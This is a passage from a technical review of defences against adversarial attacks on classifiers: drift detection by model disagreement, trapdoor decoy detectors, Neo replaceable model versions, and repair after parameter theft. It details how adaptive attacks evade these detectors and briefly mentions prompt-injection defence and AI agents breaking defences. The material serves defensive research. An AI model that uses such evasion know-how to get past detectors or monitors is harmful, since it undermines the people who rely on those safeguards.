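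### Keeping or reshuffling the split after an attack

A second experiment ran five attacks in a row over 100,000 inputs, with a chunk size of 1,000. After each update, the attacker probed the new classifier and attacked again. Without a response to the attacks, accuracy fell to between 51% and 55%. When Predict-Detect reshuffled the split, its accuracy averaged 1.9 percentage points below that of full labelling. When it kept the split, the gap was 3.6 points. MD3 raised two alarms each on the phishing pages and the digits, and none on the other datasets.

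Reshuffling required one round of labeling per attack, which came to 5% of the inputs on every dataset. Keeping the split caused one extra alarm on the mouse movements, one on the phishing pages and two on the digits, and each alarm required 1,000 labels.

The designers attribute the higher accuracy to ranking the features again after each attack. Another likely reason is that the attack inputs resemble legitimate ones on the features the old prediction model used. If the split stays the same, the new prediction model has to rely on whatever differences remain in those features. Reshuffling gives it some features on which the attacker had no reason to imitate legitimate inputs.

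But reshuffling also exposes those features to probing. An attacker who combines what he learns from successive versions could eventually imitate every feature, which would lead to data nullification. If each update put a random half of the features in the prediction model, only about one feature in 32 would still be unexposed after five versions, or one or two of the 46 features in the phishing data. The actual procedure assigns features by rank, so exposure could be faster or slower.

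The experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping the split but not how much protection is gained, because the simulated attacker started from scratch each time. The designers know of no documented attack that combines information across updates, but as a precaution they suggest retraining with the existing split first, checking accuracy by cross-validation, and reshuffling only if accuracy is too low. This is sensible where the same attackers are likely to return, but a service that faces many unrelated attackers has less reason to accept the lower accuracy.

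### How many features to hide

The designers also tried hiding 10%, 25% or 50% of the important features during a single attack. On the artificial data with the split kept, accuracy was 96% when 10% were hidden, 91% at 25% and 88% at 50%. On the other three datasets, it changed by no more than two percentage points. The system detected the attack at every setting.

Hiding only 10% increased false alarms. The system raised two alarms on the phishing pages and three on the digits, although each stream contained only one attack. The designers consider the extra alarms a minor drawback and recommend hiding 25% to 50%. Labeling 500 samples after a false alarm might be tolerable for spam, but for malware it could occupy an expert for weeks.

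A small hidden set is also easier to defeat. On the artificial data, a 10% hidden set is one feature out of ten, so an attacker who happened to copy that feature from a legitimate sample would fool both models.

### Choosing which inputs to label

In the main experiments, the defender labels every input collected after an alarm, and half of those inputs are malicious. Attacks are much rarer in most real traffic. If 5% of inputs are malicious and the defender can label only 25 out of 500, chosen at random, she should expect to find about one attack to learn from.

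Predict-Detect can use the models' disagreements to choose better examples to label. It uses up to half of the labelling budget on inputs the two models disagree about, and picks the rest at random from those they agree about. The disputed inputs are more likely to be attacks. The others supply legitimate examples for retraining and give the defender some chance of finding attacks that both models missed.

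The designers tested this on the artificial data, using the f-measure instead of accuracy. The f-measure combines the share of attacks the classifier catches with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Accuracy would be misleading because, if 10% of traffic were malicious, a classifier that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time.

| Malicious traffic | Labels, out of 500 inputs | Attacks among the labels, random choice | Attacks among the labels, using disagreement | f-measure, random choice | f-measure, using disagreement |
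|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | about 22 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 25 | 2 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 50 | 2 | about 17 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 25 | 1 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Choosing inputs to label by disagreement improves on random choice by enough to matter, though the results are noisy. When the defender labels all 500 inputs, both methods select the same ones, yet with 5% malicious traffic the reported f-measures were 0.89 and 0.94, so differences of about 0.05 may be chance. In balanced traffic with 50 labels, random choice did slightly better, at 0.92 against 0.89. On the other three datasets, choosing by disagreement beat random choice when 10% of traffic was malicious and the defender labelled 10% of the collected inputs.

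This part of the design probably shortens recovery time the most. If each input takes half an hour to label, labelling 50 instead of 500 reduces the work from 250 hours to 25. The defender still has to wait for 500 inputs to arrive, because the method needs a pool to choose from.

### What the simulation leaves out

The legitimate traffic in these experiments is unusually easy to handle. The simulator draws it at random from the data that trained the models, and this traffic never changes during the stream. The artificial dataset has only 500 points, but each stream needs 10,000 legitimate inputs, so each legitimate point appears at least 20 times on average. Models tend to agree on examples they were trained on. In a real mail service, a new newsletter format or a holiday sale could make the two models disagree without any attack. Even MD3, which Sethi and Kantardzic designed to avoid false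 alarms, raised one on each of two recorded email streams. The Predict-Detect experiments include no comparable test, so their false alarm counts are probably too low.

Attackers can also exploit false alarms. The running average includes inputs that the prediction model blocks, so an attacker could send worthless messages on which the models disagree, just to make the defender label them. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that attackers can exploit an overly reactive system to run up its labelling costs or manipulate what it learns. Predict-Detect retrains on what arrives just after an alarm, so an attacker can predict when to send such inputs. Its designers leave poisoning during retraining and interference with the labelling to future research.

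Labels in the experiments are always correct and arrive as soon as the system asks for them, so the test leaves out most of the recovery time. In fraud detection, labels can arrive late, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes, and a defender alerted after 37 transactions could still wait weeks for them. The defender could take temporary measures in the meantime, such as holding disputed transactions for review, but the experiments included none.

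Other work on drift detection reports delays in calendar time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested common detectors on shifts of four sizes. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two samples, detected 90% of the largest shifts, after two days on average, but only 30% of the smallest, after more than seven days. A detector based on another statistical distance, maximum mean discrepancy, missed shifts of every size. Predict-Detect has no such figures, and there appears to be no published independent replication to supply them.

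### Disagreement as a warning in other systems

Using disagreement to find attacks predates Predict-Detect. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, applied it to individual inputs to malware detectors, treating an ensemble's verdict on a file as unreliable if enough members disagreed. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a similar effect in that work on malicious PDF files, where the votes moved towards an even split as the attacks changed. However, all the members of such an ensemble contribute to the public answer, so a careful attacker can learn to evade them all. Predict-Detect's contribution is to hide one of the two models it compares from the attacker.

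Most later research has returned to drift without an attacker. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose a monitor called D3M. They train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The monitor samples many versions of that layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the network's usual answers. It repeats this on many batches of normal data, then raises an alarm when a new batch's highest rate exceeds, say, 95% of those values. With that threshold, it should raise a false alarm on about 5% of normal batches.

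D3M needs neither labels nor the original training data once it is running, which helps hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every device. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on medical records, tissue images and ordinary photographs, but not on attacks. All the sampled versions share the rest of the network, so an attacker who made an input look normal in the shared part might evade every version. Splitting the features, as Predict-Detect does, avoids that weakness.

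Disagreement also depends on the kind of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of an ensemble on deliberately reversed labels from recent batches, then measured how much its members disagreed. It compared small neural networks with decision trees that grow as data arrive, on 12 artificial streams without attackers. In one stream with sudden changes, the neural networks detected a change after 490 inputs on average and raised no false alarms, while the trees took 2,000 inputs and raised 18. Sá Neves and colleagues conclude that the trees adapt too rigidly for their disagreement to be a reliable signal. The result does not apply directly to Predict-Detect, which compares models trained on different features and does not reverse labels, but it casts some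 doubt on the designers' view that the type of model matters little as long as both halves are accurate.

The most important untested case is an attacker who knows about both models. The closest evidence is from malware. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated attackers who had to fool a classifier and also avoid a separate detector of unusual programs. Larger changes to a program generally helped it get past the classifier, but they could also make the detector more likely to flag it, so that fewer attacks succeeded overall. This supports adding a second model that judges the input differently. The attackers also used a tenth of the defender's training data to train substitutes for her models. Against one of the detectors, large changes backfired less when the attacker had designed them using a substitute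 for the detector instead of one for the classifier. A hidden model may therefore lose much of its value once attackers can collect enough data to copy it.

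## Trapdoors: decoy weaknesses trained into an image classifier

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, first released in 2019, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed a defence against an attacker who already has the classifier and all its parameters, whereas the simulated attackers in the Predict-Detect experiments could only probe the classifier. They train weaknesses, called trapdoors, into an image classifier. An attacker who searches the model for a way to fool it should find a trapdoor first, and the adversarial example he builds from it then has features the defender can recognise. The idea comes from honeypots, decoy computers that security teams leave exposed so that intruders reveal themselves.

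### Why a planted weakness attracts the search

Suppose a face recognition system controls a door, and an intruder wants it to identify his photograph as an employee called Alice. With white-box access, he can calculate the model's loss for the label "Alice", which falls as the model gives that label a higher probability. He can also calculate which small pixel changes would reduce the loss fastest. Standard attacks repeat this calculation, changing the photograph a little each time, until the model classifies it as Alice.

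The attacker's search is like walking downhill in fog and ending up in whichever valley is close and steep. An ordinary model has many such valleys, and the defender doesn't know where they are. Shan and colleagues add a large one by training the model to label an image "Alice" whenever it contains a certain faint pattern. They expect the search to end there because the pattern is a shorter route to that label than the model's natural weaknesses are.

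The defender looks for the pattern's effect inside the model, so the intruder's altered photograph need not visibly contain the pattern. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Images with the pattern produce similar activations in the later layers, and so should adversarial examples that exploit the same shortcut. Shan and colleagues checked this on traffic signs. In the model with a trapdoor, the activations of adversarial examples were visibly closer to those of images with the pattern than the activations of normal images were. They found no clear difference in a model without a trapdoor.

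The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds images with a trigger pattern and a wrong label to someone else's training data. Here the defender trains her own model to respond to such a pattern and records the pattern's effect.

### Training, signature and threshold

The defender first chooses a pattern for the label she wants to protect. For a single label, Shan and colleagues used a square of 6 by 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, filled with random intensities. They blended it into training images pixel by pixel:

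x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

Here x is the original pixel value, δ is the pattern's value, and m is 0.1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. Inside the square, a pixel of brightness 200 with a pattern value of 50 becomes 185, a change that is hard to notice. To protect every label, they gave each one its own pattern of five small squares scattered across the image.

The defender then trains the model to minimise

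ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ))

where F is the model, ℓ is the loss, y is the correct label, y_t is the protected label and x + Δ is the image with the pattern blended in. The first term is the ordinary loss and keeps the model accurate on normal images. The second teaches it to give the protected label whenever the pattern is present, and λ sets the balance between the two. When the defender protects several labels, she adds a trapdoor loss for each. The model needs enough patterned examples to learn from. With traffic signs, detection failed when they numbered less than about 3% of the clean images.

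After training, the defender blends the pattern into many images and averages the activations they produce just before the model's final output. This average is the trapdoor's signature, S. For a new input x with activations g(x), the system calculates the cosine similarity

cos(g(x), S) = g(x)·S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the classifier answers "Alice", the system compares the input with Alice's signature and flags it as an attack if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

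The permitted false positive rate determines the threshold. To allow a 5% rate, the defender measures similarities for known harmless images and sets the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it.

### What the two theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Both assume that the trapdoor works on nearly all images, meaning that adding its pattern makes the model give the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is small. According to the first theorem, if an adversarial example produces almost the same activations as the patterned image, the attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

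The second theorem covers attackers who start from different images than the defender used to plant the trapdoor. The total variation distance between the two collections is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If this distance is at most ρ, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ at 3% and ρ at 5%, for example, this probability is at least 92%. Shan and colleagues conclude that defenders should plant trapdoors using a large and varied set of images.

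Both theorems show that an attack resembling the trapdoor will succeed. Detection depends on the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and they describe it as a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack. Their evidence that attackers do follow it comes from experiments with six standard attack methods, in which at least 94% of the adversarial examples did. This is weak evidence about an attacker who deliberately looks for another route.

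### Results against unsuspecting attackers

The main experiments used four image datasets and six attack methods, with attackers who treated the model as unprotected. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss downward, FGSM in one step and PGD in many. CW and Elastic Net also try to keep the total change to the image small. BPDA and SPSA can attack models whose loss gradient is hard to follow directly. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether or not the model had trapdoors.

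The table gives the results with a trapdoor for every label. The detection column shows the lowest rate among the six attacks, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Data | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Lowest detection rate | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1% | None |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 50% |
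| Photographs of objects | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0% | None |
| Faces | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 50% |

Detection remained above 88% when the defender allowed only 2% false positives. Shan and colleagues describe the effect on normal accuracy as slight. It was small in percentage points, but the face model's error rate doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the digit model's rose from 0.8% to 1.4%.

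Training the classifier with trapdoors takes more passes through the training data, 30 instead of 20 for the traffic signs and faces. Each pass may also take a little longer because of the patterned images.

Trapdoors were also compared with three earlier detectors. On the photographs of objects, trapdoors caught 97% of attacks on average, while the best earlier detector caught 93% and had a higher false positive rate. When Shan and colleagues set the CW attack to produce wrong answers with high confidence, one earlier detector caught fewer than 2% of attacks, while trapdoors caught at least 97%. They suggest that trapdoors may do well here because an attack set to produce high confidence is more likely to follow the strong shortcut a trapdoor provides.

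### Results against informed attackers

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Some tried to remove the trapdoors from a copy of the model, create adversarial examples against the cleaned copy, and use them on the deployed model. One removal method, which prunes apparently redundant parts of the network, reduced the copy's normal accuracy by more than 32%, and fewer than 5% of the resulting attacks worked on the deployed model. A more precise method used full knowledge of the trapdoor pattern to make the copy unlearn it. The detector rarely recognised attacks built on that copy, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the deployed model.

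Even an attacker who obtained the original model, from before the defender added trapdoors, succeeded at most 3% of the time. Adding the trapdoors had apparently changed the model so much that the original's weaknesses did not carry over. An attacker with only black-box access could train a substitute on the deployed model's answers, but the substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks built with it.

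The defence did much worse against attacks tailored to it. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the baseline version's detection rate to 0% in two and a half hours of work. Shan and colleagues amended the design in response.

The amended detector compares only a random subset of the activations with the signature, and the defender can change the subset at any time. She can also plant several trapdoors for each label. In the final version of their paper, Shan and colleagues tested these changes against two tailored attacks on the handwritten digits. An attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original detector and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. Adding more trapdoors made little difference to this attack. Against an attacker who did not know the signature,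 the two changes together reduced the success rate to just below 40%.

Each figure comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five models, so a measured rate of 40% could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that both mitigations and stronger attacks need much more work. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then evaded the version with randomised signatures and three other published detectors almost every time. The trapdoors' designers confirmed the result for their own defence.

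### Testing detectors against attackers who adapt

The trapdoor detector scored above 94% against six standard attacks but 0% against an attack designed to evade it. Testing a detector against attackers who don't know about it therefore measures how well it recognises the attacks people already use, which may be useful if most attackers never adapt. It gives almost no indication of how the detector will perform once someone studies it. Shan and colleagues similarly urge researchers who propose defences to test their own designs against more rigorous, targeted attacks.

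Many other detectors have the same problem. Tramèr attributes the implausible claims he found mainly to a lack of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the papers showed that their detector caught a few fixed attacks and concluded that it was robust in general.

Tramèr's method for spotting implausible detector claims would probably not have exposed this one. The method subtracts the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. If the detector's claim is true, some classifier should be able to reach the resulting accuracy on images with alterations half as large. For the trapdoors on photographs of objects, that accuracy is about 76%. The best classifier Tramèr cites reached about 79% on the same data, so the trapdoor claim looked plausible by this standard. Only an attack designed for the detector showed that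 the claim was wrong.

Few defences against adversarial examples have survived this sort of test. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful of the hundreds proposed had held up. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

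Carlini and Rando's group also tested whether AI agents could do this analysis. In March 2025, their best agent broke 21% of 51 implementations from real research code. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the share is probably much higher now. If agents can design tailored attacks cheaply, defenders have less reason to assume that most attackers will use standard ones.

Evaluations of defences have improved unevenly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in material that Google's AI model reads, criticises many academic evaluations for using attackers who do not adapt to the defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes trapdoors as detecting state-of-the-art attacks accurately. But several recent detector papers, including *GeoDetect* (2026) and *GraphRectify*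 (2026), test against attackers who know about the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) on its own gave a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under an attack designed to evade it.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) test a detector trained to handle informed attackers. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, called the verifier, on images altered to fool both models. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer. They compare it with four ordinary detectors on three image datasets, attacking each detector with full knowledge of how it works. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector missed, with false positive rates of about 5%.

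| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary detector | 98% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, attack type used in its training | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, attack limiting total change instead of change per pixel | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The verifier is clearly better than the ordinary detectors, but it misses more than half of the attacks it was trained to detect, and on two datasets it misses nearly all attacks of another type. Almost all of the improvement comes from training against informed attacks; without that training, the verifier missed 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

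Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used activation signatures to make the training attacks harder to recognise. Leaving the signatures out made the verifier less accurate on normal CIFAR-10 images but better at catching attacks: it missed 51% of them instead of 57%. The comparison with the trapdoor design is loose because the signatures serve a different purpose there, but the result doesn't support the idea that activation patterns make a detector hard to evade.

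A detector that misses 57% of attacks can still help the defender notice an attack sooner if the attacker has to send many inputs. If each input has an independent 57% chance of passing, the chance that five in a row pass is about 6%. The defender must still distinguish real alarms from false ones.

### Detection delay and the cost of a reset

Trapdoors flag individual inputs, whereas Predict-Detect detects attacks only once there are enough of them to change the average over a stream. If the system blocks every input it flags, an exploitable window opens only when the detector misses an attack, so there is no alarm when the window begins.

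Earlier failed attempts may still give a warning. An attacker using standard methods, with a 6% chance of success each time, would need about 17 attempts on average, setting off about 16 alarms before succeeding. But a service that checks 10,000 harmless images a day with a 5% false positive rate would also get about 500 false alarms, so staff could overlook those 16 unless they came from the same account or targeted the same label. An informed attacker who succeeds almost every time would set off few alarms. The defender would then have to learn about the attack another way, such as through user complaints, and the trapdoor would not have shortened the detection delay.

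Flagged inputs could also help with recovery by supplying examples of current attacks. *HoneyRoute* (2026) applies a related idea to services that run language models. It sends requests that look malicious to a decoy model, an approach meant to keep attackers engaged so that defenders can study them. The paper measures the detector's accuracy, how convincing the decoy is, and the delay and other overhead of the extra step. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses "honeypot" in a different sense, training language models so that a successful attack produces an answer that looks harmful but is of little practical use.

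Shan and colleagues mention recovery only briefly, saying that the defender can reset the trapdoor and the detector if an attacker compromises them. They don't report how much time or other resources a reset takes. They say that changing the random subset of activations takes almost no computing time, but this adjusts the detector, not the trapdoors.

A full reset would presumably mean choosing new patterns, retraining the model, recording new signatures and thresholds, then checking and deploying the result. The reported training overhead allows only a rough estimate of the work. For the face model, 30 passes over about 376,000 images is about 11 million image presentations, but Shan and colleagues do not say how many hours this takes.

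Unlike ordinary retraining, a reset would not require the defender to collect or label examples of the attack, because she makes the new patterns herself. Collecting and labeling took 48 of the 144 hours in the invented mail filter example. Skipping that step would save even more time for malware, but all the trapdoor experiments used images, and a faint pattern has no obvious equivalent in a working program.

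The reset would be worthwhile only if old attacks stopped working on the new model. They might, because in the failed removal attempts, adversarial examples made on a model without trapdoors rarely fooled the version with them. But a reset would replace one set of trapdoors with another, and Shan and colleagues report no test of whether attacks transfer between two such models. Designers of replaceable models, such as Neo, also need to know whether old attacks would work on the replacement after a theft.

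Even if old attacks failed on the new model, an attacker who obtained it could look for a new attack. Suppose a reset takes 24 hours and each new model withstands attack for two and a half hours, the time Carlini needed for the first break. The classifier would be exposed about 90% of the time, even if the defender noticed every break immediately. A real attacker might need longer, because Carlini had early access to the defence's code, but later breaks might take less time, because the attacker could reuse most of the work from the first.

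## Neo: model versions that can replace a stolen classifier

If someone steals a classifier's parameters, a newly trained replacement may still be vulnerable to the thief's attacks, because adversarial examples often transfer. An input made to fool one model often fools another model trained for the same task. The thief can therefore prepare attacks on his own computer, where nobody sees his failed attempts, and use them against the replacement.

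*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a model that helps Gmail send each attached file to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model, so attackers didn't need to steal its parameters. Attacks that changed ten bytes of a file fooled the published model about 90% of the time and an ordinary retrained copy 35% of the time. Attackers who trained several copies of their own came close to the original success rate.

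A replacement trained on new data might differ more from the stolen classifier, but some data takes years to collect. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of about 10,000 skin lesion images that took 20 years to assemble. The paper introduces Neo, a system that reuses the original data to train many versions of a classifier and gives each replacement a filter for inputs made to fool the stolen versions.

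### Hidden data for each version

For each label, the owner picks a set of images unrelated to the task, which Shan and colleagues call a hidden distribution. In a classifier for ten kinds of object, one version might learn to label one group of similar faces "aeroplane" and another group "frog", and the next version would learn different faces. The owner keeps these sets off the server that runs the classifier.

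The faces come from an image generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture. Similar lists produce similar faces, so the owner can make a new hidden distribution by choosing a random list and sampling others near it. A thief can't try every list because there are far too many.

Each version has the same architecture and starts from scratch. Training minimises

Σ ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · Σ ℓ(l, F(h))

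where F is the model and ℓ is the loss. The first sum covers the ordinary images x with their correct labels y. The second covers the hidden images h with their assigned labels l, and λ sets the balance. A further term makes ordinary and hidden images with the same label produce similar activations, so that a thief cannot easily separate what the model learned from each.

All versions are trained to classify ordinary images the same way, but each is also trained on its own faces, which shifts its decision boundaries slightly. The shift is too small to stop most attacks. Without the filter, attacks built on stolen versions fooled the next version 86.6% of the time on average.

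### How the filter compares versions

An attacker usually adjusts an image until the stolen model gives the wrong label with very high confidence. The replacement may give the same wrong label, but its confidence tends to be lower because the attacker fitted the image to the stolen model. On ordinary images, both versions have about the same confidence.

The filter takes the label y that the current version gives to an input x. It then calculates

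Δ(x) = max over j of [ℓ(F_current(x), y) − ℓ(F_j(x), y)]

where F_j is the j-th stolen version and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to y. The filter flags x if Δ(x) is at least a threshold T.

Suppose the stolen model gives "frog" a probability of 99.9% and the current one gives it 40%. Their losses are 0.001 and 0.916, so Δ is about 0.92. For an ordinary picture of a frog, with probabilities of 97% and 95%, Δ is only 0.02.

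As with trapdoors, the owner uses known harmless images to set T for the false positive rate she will accept. She sets T again after every theft, because each theft adds another stolen version to the filter.

Shan and colleagues also analyse a simplified case, using squared loss, in which the two models' outputs near the altered image are parallel straight lines separated by a constant D. If the stolen model misses the attacker's target by u, its loss is u² and the replacement's is (u + D)², a gap of D² + 2uD. If the attacker keeps u between −√γ and √γ, the gap is at least D(D − 2√γ), which is positive once D exceeds 2√γ and grows as D increases. Real networks need not differ by a constant, so the main evidence for the filter is experimental.

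### How many thefts Neo survived

Shan and colleagues count a recovery as successful if attacks built from all the stolen versions succeed against the replacement at most 20% of the time. They trained 100 versions for each of four tasks and chose at random which ones the attacker had stolen. The table uses a false positive rate of 5%. Its detection column gives the lowest detection rate among three attack methods.

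| Data | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, Neo | Attacks detected after one theft | Thefts survived, PGD | Thefts survived, CW | Thefts survived, Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects (10 labels) | 92.1% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin lesions (7 labels) | 83.3% | 82.9% | 99.6% | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces (1,283 labels) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
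| ImageNet photographs (1,000 labels) | 78.5% | 77.9% | 99.5% | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Neo reduces normal accuracy only slightly. After one theft, the filter caught at least 98.9% of attacks when the owner allowed 1% false positives. The allowed false positive rate matters more as thefts accumulate. Against PGD, Neo withstood about four thefts when the owner allowed no false positives and about seven when the owner allowed 4%.

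Neo did better against CW and Elastic Net, probably because these methods fit their images more closely to the stolen model. An attacker with several stolen versions can look for an image that fools them all, but that image will fit each version less closely. On the photographs of objects, the average Δ for PGD attacks fell from 1.62 after one theft to 0.60 after seven, and the detection rate fell to 81%.

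The 20% limit is generous. Shan and colleagues justify it partly by saying that classifiers for such tasks often misclassify close to 20% of ordinary images, but their own object classifier misclassified only 8.6%. They also point out that the attacker would need at least five attempts on average. That might deter an intruder at a guarded door, but someone uploading banned images could easily make ten attempts, which at 20% each would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

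Still, none of the four alternatives they tested survived more than 1.8 thefts on average. One gave each version its own trapdoors, which are decoy weaknesses that several of the same researchers had designed earlier. It survived an average of 0.9 to 1.6 thefts, so resetting trapdoors after a theft would probably work only once or twice.

### Training replacements before a theft

The owner needs no examples of an attack to train a new version, so she can do it in advance. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same university group, points out that with a spare version, the owner can avoid both leaving a stolen model in service and shutting the service down while training a replacement. She would only have to set the filter's threshold, check the new version and deploy it.

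The Neo paper gives the number of passes through the training data but not how long they took. Ding and colleagues report that one pass for a similar object classifier on a single graphics processor took 34.8 seconds with hidden data and 34.6 seconds without it. At that speed, Neo's 100 passes would take about an hour. On the skin images, hidden data increased the time per pass more, from 194 seconds to 334.

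Running the filter takes more computation with every theft, because each input has to go through all the stolen versions. After seven thefts, processing an image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5 for the object classifier, and 91 instead of 13 for ImageNet. Extra processors can reduce the delay but not the total computation. The stolen versions also have to stay on the server, so a new intruder who breaks in after six thefts gets all seven versions at once.

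### Thefts that nobody notices

Both papers assume that the owner discovers the theft. Ding and colleagues consider this realistic because companies can use intrusion detection systems and file access logs, or trace harmful errors back to the model. But thieves who copy a file and use it sparingly may leave little evidence.

Neo does not help until the owner knows that a version has been stolen. The first version has no filter, and later filters miss attacks built on the version currently in service. Such an attack makes the current version's loss almost zero, so subtracting a stolen version's loss gives a result near or below zero, and the filter lets the input through. If a thief copies the model in March and the owner finds out in September, having a spare ready shortens the six months of exposure by at most a few hours or days.

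The owner could instead replace the model every month without waiting for evidence of a theft. A stolen version would be current for at most a month. But to stop later attacks built on that version, the filter would have to treat every retired version as stolen, and an intruder would find them all on the server. Neither paper tests monthly replacement.

### Attackers who know about Neo

Shan and colleagues tested seven attacks tailored to Neo. The attackers had a tenth of the training data and everything on the server, including the image generator. On the photographs of objects, the most effective attack reduced the number of thefts Neo survived from 7.1 to 5.4. Most of the others reduced the number by less than one.

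Neo's designers, Shan and colleagues, ran these tests themselves, and they expect that someone could design stronger attacks. The trapdoor defence also did well in its designers' tests before Carlini broke it.

A later test by Ding and colleagues casts more doubt on the original figures, even though it used a standard attack. After seven object classifiers were stolen, PGD attacks on the eighth succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 56.1% of the time with it. That result clearly fails Neo's own criterion, whereas the original paper reported success after the same number of thefts. Differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap. For example, the later one added hidden data for only one label and trained each version for 20 passes instead of 100. Even so, owners can't count on Neo still working after seven thefts.

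### Choosing hidden data instead of drawing it at random

Ding and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to Neo's random choice of hidden data. They prove this for a simple classifier with two features, a straight boundary and one hidden point per version: two versions can have no successful attacks in common, but only if their hidden points lie on opposite sides of an axis. Random choice puts both points on the same side half the time.

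For neural networks, Neo alters generated images until their activations are close to one chosen point, away from the activations of ordinary images. It trains 50 candidate versions with different points, attacks each using all the stolen versions, and deploys the one that resists best. The table shows how often PGD attacks succeeded against the replacement on the photographs of objects.

| Versions stolen | Without filter | With Neo's filter |
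|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% |

Unlike Neo's versions, the first replacement resists most attacks even without a filter. Even with the filter, the method meets the 20% criterion only up to the fourth theft. Training all 50 candidates would take almost ten hours at the reported speed, and Ding and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet because of the computation required.

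### Repairing the stolen model instead of replacing it

In *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (2026), Shin, Yun and Bae keep the stolen model instead of replacing it. They freeze its parameters and insert a small trainable module near its input. The owner attacks the model herself and trains the module to correct the effects of these attacks. After another theft, she resets the module and trains it again.

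On small photographs, one such model classified 74.7% of attack images correctly after training on 5% of the data. Fine-tuning the whole model on adversarial examples took 30 passes through the data to reach 75.0%. With a different architecture, the module reached 74.2%, while full fine-tuning eventually reached 81.6%. A full pass with that architecture took about 700 seconds, so training on 5% of the data would take about 35. Recovery could therefore be very quick without a stock of spare versions.

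Shin and colleagues also report stable accuracy against an attacker who had kept 30 stolen models, and they compare this with the 8 to 10 thefts they say Neo withstood. The comparison is weak because they used Neo's published figures and a different measure of success. They tested only small images and leave larger models to future work.

In Gmail, Google has replaced the published file classifier with a version that uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before classifying them. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attacks succeeded only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and the service needs to run only one version of the model.

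A thief who took both the key and the parameters could still attack the new classifier directly. The owner could then train another version with a new key, and the test with 512 other keys suggests that old attacks would mostly fail against it. But Nasr and colleagues did not test a series of thefts or report how long a replacement takes.

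## Regularised adversarial training: preparing an image classifier for later updates

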